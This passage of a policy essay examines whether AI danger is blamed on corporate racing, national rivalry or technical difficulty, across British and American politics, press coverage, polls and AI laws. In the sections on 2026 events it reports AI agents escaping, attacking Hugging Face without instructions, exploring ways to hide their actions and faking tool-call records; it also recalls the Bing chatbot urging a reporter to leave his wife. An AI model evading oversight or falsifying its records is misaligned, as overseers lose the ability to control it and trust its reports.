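In an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, Ian Hogarth called for a slower race to what he called God-like AI. In June the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on studying the most capable models and making them safer. In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He had made the same complaint in the essay, but in the announcement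 he did not mention the race between companies.

The officials who announced the appointment praised Hogarth's commercial experience and knowledge of the industry, but did not discuss the essay or explain why someone who blamed the race should run a body that studied models. Part of the reason is that the government had committed the money in April, before it chose him, and wanted the taskforce to help Britain exploit AI as well as make it safe.

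Britain also had little power over the race. Most of the leading companies were American, and the taskforce depended on their promise to give it early or priority access to their models. Hogarth's proposed "Island" for advanced research needed other governments to agree, but he could start hiring researchers at once. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his appeal to specialists who wanted to "build out state capacity in AI safety".

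Testing is also a reasonable, though partial, response to a race. A company about to launch a product has a reason to judge its own tests generously, which a government tester with no launch date to meet does not share. Better tests could also help companies resist the pressure to hurry, as Askell and colleagues had argued. Hogarth could therefore have taken the job without changing his mind about the cause. He had to give up some of his investments in AI companies to take it, which at least reduced his financial interest in the race.

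In October 2023, a few days before an international summit on AI safety, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave an unusually clear official account of the causes of AI danger. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and that "even they don't always fully understand" what their models could become capable of. They also had incentives, he said, to compete to build the best models fastest. He concluded that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework".

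Sunak's comparison with pupils marking their own homework fits both technical difficulty and corporate racing. A pupil can't mark his work accurately if he doesn't understand the subject, and may not mark it honestly if he wants to finish first. Sunak voiced a mild form of each diagnosis but didn't say which mattered more.

Sunak did not propose to make the companies slow down. CBI (2023), a statement from a leading British business group, welcomed his confirmation that the country would not "rush to regulate". A critic quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies expert comment to journalists, objected that Sunak did not trust companies to assess their own work but seemed content to let them carry on.

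Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which he launched at the summit in early November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its purpose was to keep Britain and humanity from being surprised by "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute would keep the taskforce's safety research and testing, while finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI industry would stay with the technology ministry. That gave the researchers a narrower job than Hogarth had started with, with aims less likely to conflict.

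The institute was mainly a remedy for ignorance, since being surprised by an advance means not having known it was coming. But testing helps mainly with ignorance of what a model can do, and less with ignorance of how to make it pursue the right goals. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the second progress report of the UK government's taskforce, explained that a system approaching expert skill at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks. That would be true even if the system were perfectly aligned and its makers had taken their time, because people would be carrying out the attacks.

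The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that AI was "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us" and that people had the power to direct it. But the institute could not forbid anything. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests leading systems before their release, advises governments and works with AI companies to make their systems safer. It has also funded outside research on alignment, which brings it closer to the technical-difficulty diagnosis. Britain's response addressed gaps in knowledge but not the competition between companies.

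### The Bletchley Declaration

At the Bletchley Park summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

The governments said this could happen through deliberate misuse of the models or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these issues arise "in part because those capabilities are not fully understood", which makes them hard to predict. This is a cautious version of the technical-difficulty diagnosis. The words "in part" leave room for other causes, but the governments did not name any.

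The Bletchley Declaration does not mention a race or competition between companies. It does cite "the acceleration of investment in technology", along with the rapid and uncertain rate of change, as a reason why understanding the risks was urgent, but it does not say that investors were pressing companies to be careless. The omission of competition is noticeable because Sunak had spoken of it only a week earlier. The text gives no reason, but perhaps the twenty-nine signatories could agree more easily on a gap in scientific knowledge than on a criticism of companies that some of them were eager to attract.

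The Declaration also differs from Yudkowsky's position. Its signatories gave developers of the most powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing and other appropriate measures. That makes sense if developers who try to make their systems safe can succeed, which Yudkowsky did not expect. The governments wanted more research, shared tests and more openness from companies. Each country would choose its own rules, which should be proportionate and favourable to innovation.

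The governments had accepted that knowledge was missing, but not that this was a reason to stop. Their main joint effort was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which matches the cause they gave for the danger. A government statement to the UK Parliament listed one of the results, a report led by Yoshua Bengio on the state of the science. Ministers had also encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, but this did not limit how fast the companies could compete.

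### A race to win

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan under the heading "Winning the Race". President Trump's officials compared the contest for global dominance in AI to the space race. They wanted to remove regulations that slowed companies down, build data centres and power supplies quickly, and persuade allies to use American technology. They saw the danger as the United States losing, so they treated the competition that had worried Armstrong and Shulman as a reason to hurry.

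The plan nevertheless contains a version of the technical-difficulty diagnosis. It acknowledges that people poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models and often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposes government research into interpretability and control. But it presents the problem mainly as an obstacle to using AI, especially in defence, where an unpredictable system could lead to deaths. Someone can accept that the science is immature and conclude that the country needs to finish it before China does. The plan does not conclude from the technical difficulty that companies should wait.

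British ministers also spoke more about national advantage by then. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, predicted that countries which used AI in their national interest would be "the economic superpowers of the future". He was also responsible for the AI Security Institute, so his department was testing frontier models for danger while urging the country to exploit them. The two jobs are compatible, since a government may want both to benefit from a technology and to understand its risks. But Kyle treated competition as an opportunity, whereas Sunak had treated it as a reason to distrust the companies' own tests.

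### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this way of talking could do harm even if no race was taking place. They argued that talk of winning discourages the slow discussion needed to make AI safe and widely beneficial, and that it can persuade a rival to start racing. An actual race would then encourage the racers to neglect safety and could lead to conflict.

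Katja Grace's two-sided game can show how the talk might produce the race, though she did not use it for this purpose. A side that builds loses 6 units on average if its rival builds and 1 if not, while a side that holds back loses 10 if its rival builds and nothing if not. If a government can't see whether its rival is building but believes the probability is *q*, its expected loss is 1 + 5*q* from building and 10*q* from holding back. Building is therefore the better choice when *q* is above 0.2.

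If each government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is building, both do better to hold back. They do better to build if speeches and newspaper articles raise that estimate to 30 per cent. Each can then point to the other's programme as proof that it was right, although neither had a programme when the speeches began. The argument holds whatever the exact threshold, as long as each side would build if its rival did and hold back if its rival held back.

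The "missile gap" of around 1960 is a partial precedent. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, campaigned on a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist, and the United States then expanded its own missile force. The false belief probably sped up the arms race, but it did not create it, since the Soviet Union was a real rival with missiles of its own.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which questioned the evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence and warned that acting on this belief could help make it true. His case is weaker if China is already racing, because keeping quiet about a rival's programme won't stop it. But even then, a government has to know what its rival is racing towards. If the rival wants to put useful AI into its factories, it is a commercial competitor, and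 a government could slow work on superintelligence without falling far behind it.

The word "race" can cover several different contests. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mentions an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Its contributors disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation, argues that fierce rivalry leads both companies and countries to cut corners. He thinks this is already visible in commercial AI and will matter more as systems become more capable.

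Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI and may therefore miscalculate. A faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Her argument is weakest on openness, because states and companies that are competing hard have good reasons to hide their progress. The editors of Kreps and colleagues recognise that competitive pressure might make transparency less likely. Openness could also add risk, since in the 2013 race model, racers who learn that they are close together may cut more corners.

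Nobody has measured how much talk of a national race speeds up AI development. Microsoft and Google were already competing over search in early 2023 and needed no encouragement from politicians. The effect on legislation is easier to see, because politicians cite the race to explain why they oppose new rules.

### Congress and the White House in 2026

In early August 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, responded on 13 September that if Congress tried to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he wanted members to meet with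 the leading AI executives instead.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the companies. This follows when AI is seen as a race with China, because American companies are then on the legislators' side, and a complaint that they are going too fast sounds like a complaint that the country is winning. Yet some of the executives Johnson wanted to consult were themselves asking to slow down.

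Trump replied a day after Johnson. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, he called the fears a "hoax". MeriTalk reports that he also said the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could benefit China. These arguments are separate, because existing authority over the danger matters only if the danger is real, and in that case it has to be weighed against the risk of helping China. Trump did not explicitly adopt either diagnosis.

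On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked its leaders to advance legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. Their letter cited the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that OpenAI's agents explored ways to conceal or falsify records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained faked *tool calls*, the entries that record an agent's use of other software. They described the faking as small-scale.

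The ten members wrote that "we cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols" or on the companies' own choice of which incidents to report. According to FedScoop, they also noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for about a week. In the passages that the two outlets quote, the members blamed poor testing and poor supervision, and did not say that a rival's launch had hurried anyone.

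The robust monitoring and independent oversight that the ten members wanted would address that failure. An auditor can easily discover that nobody watched the agents for a week. But part of the members' evidence points to a harder problem. If agents learn to falsify the records that auditors read, better supervision will depend on technical methods that may not exist yet. The letter therefore fits the technical-difficulty diagnosis better than its wording suggests, though its signatories did not adopt that diagnosis.

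Their timing was poor, because the House was about to leave for the midterm election campaign and Johnson cancelled the last day of votes. In the Senate, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. His request shows that fear of China and distrust of the companies can go together. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted a ban on superintelligence. Senators on the Commerce Committee were negotiating a bipartisan bill. OpenAI was the bill's strongest supporter, but Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared it would let the industry regulate itself.

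Investigators meanwhile looked at what particular companies had done. Hawley, who in 2023 had wanted to let people sue, led a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can punish a company for misleading customers but not for failing to solve alignment. The FTC also enforces competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, so companies that agreed to slow down might need its permission.

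On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing the need for guardrails, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord addresses corporate carelessness, but only weakly, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord does little about racing, since a company can have an auditor and still train its next model as fast as possible. An agreement among all the leading developers could in principle relieve the pressure to race, but they have little reason to trust a promise that nobody can enforce.

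### The Democrats' demands in November

By late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that recent advances raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release their next models. Researchers had not found technical ways to control the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

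In *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*, Mills (2026) collected responses from four senators on 25 November. Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. Chris Van Hollen complained that "big tech" refused to stop. Sanders said that the people creating AI feared it could soon escape their control, and asked Congress to pause advanced development immediately.

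Van Hollen blamed the companies, since a company that refuses to stop could stop. Sanders, who has spent much of his career attacking large corporations, gave the more technical explanation, and his remedy follows from it. If the builders don't know how to control what they are building, examiners can confirm the problem but can't solve it. Kelly's proposal suits insiders who think a fix is within reach, provided the examiners can delay a release until somebody finds it. Amodei had already promised to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic, so Kelly was asking Congress to require something that at least one company had offered.

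These short public statements reveal little about which cause the senators would choose if asked. But the question had changed since Blumenthal wondered whether Altman was worried about jobs. Senators were now discussing whether companies should be allowed to build systems they might be unable to control. In the remarks that Mills quotes, none of the four mentioned competition between the companies.

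## What journalists and the public took up

Unlike the senators, American reporters had been writing about competition between AI companies since early 2023. They focused on founders and chief executives who knew and often distrusted one another, which made the race seem to depend more on personality than theorists in the 2010s had thought. Nobody has counted how often journalists blame the race and how often they blame the difficulty of controlling AI. Researchers have counted other things in the coverage, mostly the kinds of harm it reports.

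### What researchers have counted

Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied news coverage of AI from before ChatGPT. *Mainframes* (2020) analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. A growing number described AI as a competition, but they made up a shrinking share of all articles about AI. *Contending Frames* (2021) compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Both papers focus mainly on rivalry between great powers, so their figures concern the race between countries and are of little use for judging coverage of the race between companies.

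For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven kinds from an AI risk repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One article could report several kinds. Of the American articles, 37.3 per cent reported social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 per cent reported misuse by malicious people, and 20 per cent reported failures and limitations of the systems themselves.

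These are counts of harms, not causes. In MIT's list, competition between developers is grouped with inequality and pollution under social and economic harm, and AI that pursues its own goals is grouped with ordinary unreliability under system failures. Allaham and colleagues published only the totals for the seven kinds, so readers cannot separate out either diagnosis. MIT also classifies risks by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system produced the harm and whether it was deliberate, but the study did not use that classification.

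The study does show political differences in whom American outlets blame. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda, and left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. In these warnings, both sides blamed political opponents and put little blame on corporate racing or technical difficulty. When they covered system failures, right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and left-wing outlets more about chatbots with weak safeguards.

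In a companion paper covering 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found 16,312 articles that reported harm. Of these, 50.6 per cent concerned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 7.24 per cent concerned existential risks, which included both AI that works against human interests and wars that AI might start. While labelling a sample by hand, the researchers had identified "structure and power" and "AI governance" as separate kinds of risk, and complaints about the companies would probably belong there. They dropped these two categories, among others, because GPT-4o recognised them too unreliably.

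The two papers use the same news database and cover the same period, so they are not independent evidence. Both also miss most paywalled articles, which probably include much of the longest reporting on the companies.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied the lessons that news stories convey. They compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024, with 4,000 articles on other subjects. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to a few keywords. North American stories were more likely than the rest to yield "greed", "exploitation", "risk" and "skepticism", and less likely to yield "cooperation" or "competitiveness".

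A moral about greed comes close to blame because it attributes a bad motive to someone. But a company can be greedy without a rival, and a moral about risk fits either diagnosis. The study counted "competitiveness" as a positive value, alongside progress and prosperity, so it would have scored an article praising a country for keeping up in AI as good news.

North American articles about AI were less likely to be negative than other North American articles. Piper and Pearman estimated the chances at 33 and 41 per cent. North American stories about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but only 5 points more likely once the researchers allowed for the generally negative tone. Warnings about AI in American newspapers may therefore partly reflect how negative those newspapers are in general.

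The closest thing to a count of causes is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme popular with technologists, said about AI risk between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each opinion into its premises, including unstated ones, and grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism. The guests' pessimistic arguments about existential risk fell into 32 groups. In the largest, 12 speakers argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people.

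None of the 32 mechanisms is a race between companies. The closest are progress outrunning safety work (nine speakers) and too little funding for safety research (three). Some optimists found rivalry reassuring. Two guests expected powerful AIs with different goals to keep one another in check, and one thought competition would stop any developer from getting too far ahead. These labels would miss a guest who mentioned racing as one step in a longer argument, and Fridman's guests are not a representative sample. Still, guests on a popular podcast were discussing technical difficulty, including in the years when the press was writing about the race.

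Even people who work on AI find it hard to assign responsibility for its effects. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 of them in 2021 and 2023 and also analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They list attributing responsibility among four difficulties that lead people to rely on ready-made frames. Their framework separates the dispute over how AI comes about, by design or by growth from huge amounts of computation, from the dispute over whether to slow it down. It does not count how many people on each side of these disputes blame companies.

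### Rivals with names

A few prominent pieces show how journalists took up the idea of a race, though they are not a representative sample. In February 2023 *TIME* magazine put the AI arms race on its cover. The reporters, Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo, described how Microsoft and Google had changed their strategies within weeks of ChatGPT's success. They wrote that safety research was becoming a lower priority, and they compared the companies to social media firms that had put growth first. The article came out a month before the pause letter, so the reporters cannot have got the idea of a race from that campaign.

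Chow and Perrigo also covered alignment, citing an estimate from the AI safety company Conjecture that 80 to 120 people in the world worked on it full time, while thousands of engineers worked on making AI more capable. In an article about an arms race, the figure is mainly evidence that the companies had chosen to neglect alignment, though someone who blames technical difficulty might use it to show how little anyone knew.

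In December 2023 the *New York Times* ran a series on the rivalries behind the leading labs. Its best-known article, "Ego, Fear and Money", opens with Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where he argued about AI with his friend Larry Page, a founder of Google. Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over the digital minds of the future. Musk feared what Google would do with AI and helped found OpenAI as a counterweight. Some OpenAI employees later came to distrust their own company and left to start Anthropic.

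The reporters noticed that the people who said they were most worried about AI were also among the most determined to build it, each believing that nobody else would do it safely. In their account, fear of AI helped cause the race. Even Yudkowsky contributed, by introducing the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, an early investor.

The 2013 model of racing incentives by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can account for personal quarrels, because it includes a variable for enmity between teams. The *New York Times* was in effect reporting on that variable when it covered the founders' quarrels. Its reporting could not show how much would have changed if the founders had been friends, because in the model five fairly friendly teams still run a dangerous race.

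Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on interviews with many current and former employees, blames the companies more severely and the race less. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires because, she argues, they take data and natural resources that belong to others, depend on badly paid workers, such as the Kenyans who sorted disturbing text for OpenAI, and defend this by saying that a worse empire would otherwise win. In her account, the race is partly their justification for what they want to do anyway. She also treats people who predict doom and people who predict abundance as rival factions of one faith in superintelligence.

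Hao's complaints would still apply if OpenAI had no competitors and had solved alignment, so her book belongs with the work of critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix. Readers may finish it angry at OpenAI without accepting that corporate racing is to blame for AI danger.

By September 2026, reporters could quote the companies' own staff. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, at least three outlets put his phrase "gambling with our lives" in their headlines. Quoting a phrase is not the same as adopting it, but editors choose which quotation goes in the headline. They could have used his question about training a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind, which states the technical problem. "Gambling" suggests a person who knows the odds and bets anyway. Technical material still appeared further down, such as Evan Hubinger's remarks on alignment in The Next Web's article.

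Other journalists tried to explain the warnings themselves. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a textbook collective action problem, which explains the danger without blaming anyone. Outlook India wrote of executives warning about "the race they started", which attributes the race to them. The Associated Press asked what the executives stood to gain. All three focused on the companies' relations with one another or with the public, although many of those involved had been frightened by an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out without instructions.

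### Why rivals are easier to report

The attention to rivalry between companies may owe as much to how reporters work as to the evidence, though nobody has tested this interpretation. A race happens in public and produces news, as when one company launches a product and another hurries its own. The people involved give interviews, resign, sue one another and leave e-mails behind. If a company did cut short its safety checks, someone probably knows, and a reporter who hears the claim can look for a memo and ask two employees about it.

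Goal specification gives reporters much less to cover. Not knowing how to give a machine the right goals is an ongoing problem, with no particular event to report. A reporter can ask experts whether it is soluble, but they disagree, and no document can settle the question. The best evidence is often a thought experiment about paperclips, which an editor may reasonably consider philosophy rather than news. The problem also has no human culprit, which Gamson thought was necessary for people to feel indignant.

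One famous article did cover the technical problem. In February 2023, the week of the *TIME* story, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Nobody at Microsoft had wanted this. The article worked as a story because the machine had a name, a voice and what looked like motives. It suggests that reporters can cover technical difficulty when a system misbehaves in front of them, though readers may then see a person with bad intentions rather than a system with a badly specified goal.

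If this interpretation is right, the amount of coverage is poor evidence about which diagnosis is correct. Reporters would find more stories about racing because it is easier to cover, even if technical difficulty were the larger problem.

### Whom the public trusts

Pollsters ask about trust in AI companies far more often than about the cause of AI danger. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

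The Seismic question is about developers' intentions, so a "no" comes close to blame, but it does not show why people think developers do not care about them. In Seismic's focus groups, a respondent from Illinois complained that the "tech bros" "just see dollar signs", and one from Florida said that capitalism could not run without exploiting cheap labour. Both were talking about greed and inequality, and neither is quoted mentioning competitors. Many respondents also brought up social media companies, as the senators had in 2023. People may partly be extending an older distrust to AI companies.

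In several experiments cited by Anthis and colleagues, people also readily attributed moral agency and responsibility to AI systems. Blaming the chatbot fits neither diagnosis, because both are about the people who built it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Institute was campaigning for almost exactly that position, and few people will tell a pollster that they object to waiting for proof of safety. The requirement for proof resembles the technical-difficulty diagnosis, but someone who thinks companies are merely hasty could also want it, so the answer shows support for a remedy more than a belief about the cause.

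Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would best answer the question, in which everyone reads the same account of a harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and only the explanation varies. Some participants would read that the company had hurried because of a rival, and others that no known method could have made the agents reliable. Researchers would then ask whom each group blamed and what it wanted the government to do. Experiments so far have varied the harm rather than the explanation.

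### Whether extinction warnings work

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI risks Americans found most compelling. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, 15 times each, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers concluded that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

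They did not doubt the danger and disputed only how to present it, which Benford and Snow call a frame resonance dispute. Early warnings of extinction had moved them to act, but they thought this made them unusual. They offered three psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They conceded that they had no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

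Each question in the test had one winning message and one losing message, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly, or none had. The test measured which message people preferred, not whether any message made them sign a petition. Focus groups also gave a reason for caution about the winner, since participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

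Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also affected the results. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Other evidence suggests that people do respond to extinction warnings. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut such warnings out. The headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite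 polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic survey, similar shares worried about its effect on relationships (60 per cent) and jobs (57 per cent).

The difficulty may be getting people to act on the concern. AI still ranked low when people listed important problems. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no internet searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. They admit that search data are volatile, but the timing fits their argument that people respond to harms they can imagine in their own families.

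Those stories also gave readers someone to blame. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI that month. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release a model before Google announced a rival one. If a court found this to be true, it would be a clear case of corporate racing. So a campaign that talked about children and avoided extinction could still spread the view that companies are to blame.

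The strongest reason to doubt that the result still holds is that the world has changed since October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They attribute its success to viewers knowing about Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the bombing of cities. When they ran their test, loss of control over AI had no such precedent. Since July 2026 it has had a small one, the attack on Hugging Face, and Coxon's post drew an enormous audience. But the number of views doesn't show how people would vote, and the attack didn't hurt anyone in a way that a parent could picture. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether the ranking has changed.

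## Whom each diagnosis would regulate

Legislators have to decide who must obey an AI law, and how rich a company or how powerful a system must be before the law applies. Technical difficulty, corporate racing and the national race each suggest a different answer, and the laws and bills written since 2024 show which answers legislators preferred.

### From the cause to the regulated party

If technical difficulty is the main cause, training a powerful system is dangerous whoever does it, so the same rule should apply to a university, a defence ministry and a company with excellent motives. Ideally the rule would apply above a certain level of capability, but nobody can measure what a system can do until it exists. Legislators who want to act earlier therefore usually set the threshold by the computing power used in training.

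If corporate racing is the main cause, the same training run could be fairly safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. The law should then change companies' reasons to hurry. If a company saves money by not preventing a harm, liability makes it pay for that harm. Auditors can discover skipped tests, and whistleblower protection lets employees report them without losing their jobs. An *antitrust waiver*, an exemption from competition law, would let rivals agree to slow down together.

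If the danger is losing a national race, the rival state is the one to restrain. No legislature can command a foreign government, so in practice the law restricts domestic companies that might supply that rival and leaves domestic AI developers as free as possible.

| Diagnosis | Whom to regulate | Where to draw the line | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Anyone who trains a powerful system, including governments, universities and well-meaning firms | Capability, or computing power as a substitute | Bans, permission before training |
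| Corporate racing | Competing companies | Conduct and commercial incentives | Liability, audits, whistleblower protection, an antitrust waiver |
| National race | The rival state, through its suppliers | Nationality | Export controls, few rules at home |

Some measures could suit either diagnosis, depending on their details. If developers are liable only for negligence, liability mainly punishes those that cut corners. Under strict liability, a developer must pay regardless of the precautions it took, so even a careful company has a reason not to build a system it doubts it can control. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers. One is from Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, the other from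 the Democratic representative Lori Trahan. The standard of care in each bill would determine which diagnosis it suits.

### Counting computing power

Among the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to regulating the activity itself. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold is harmless, and the European Commission can add a model below it to the group because of its capabilities. The Act applies to any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that puts such a model on the European market, even free of charge and regardless of the developer's revenue.

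Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed and used only for scientific research. Both exemptions are hard to reconcile with the technical-difficulty diagnosis.

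California's legislature chose a higher threshold in its 2024 bill SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The threshold depended on the cost of training, not the developer's revenue, so a start-up with rich backers and no customers would have had to comply if it trained such a model. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

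When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, one of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A supporter of the technical-difficulty diagnosis could agree that computing power is a poor measure of capability, but would conclude that California needed a wider law. The veto left the state without one for another year.

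### Adding a revenue test

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the law keeps the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the threshold need only publish some information about new models, report dangerous incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

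SB 53 therefore tests both the activity and the company. If even careful builders are likely to fail, a regulator can't judge the danger from a company's revenue. Revenue is also an unreliable guide to corporate racing. A start-up trying to catch up, like the weaker team in the 2013 race model, may be more tempted to cut corners than a rich company.

A simpler reason for the revenue test is that it spares small businesses the cost of complying. That reason has little to do with what makes AI dangerous. Tests based on wealth also suit people who worry, as Senator Cory Booker did in 2023, that a few large companies will control the technology, because a law that only those companies could afford to obey might strengthen them.

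New York made a similar change. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. The final version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold instead, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Utah, a Republican's bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds failed in the state Senate in 2026.

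Illinois went further on checking compliance with its SB 315, which will require developers to have annual independent audits of whether they follow the state's safeguards, starting in 2028. Broadband Breakfast describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Compliance audits suit the corporate-racing diagnosis, because an auditor can show that a company promised a test and didn't run it. But a company that ran every test properly would pass even if the auditor found that none of them could detect a model hiding its aims.

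### The FRONTIER Act

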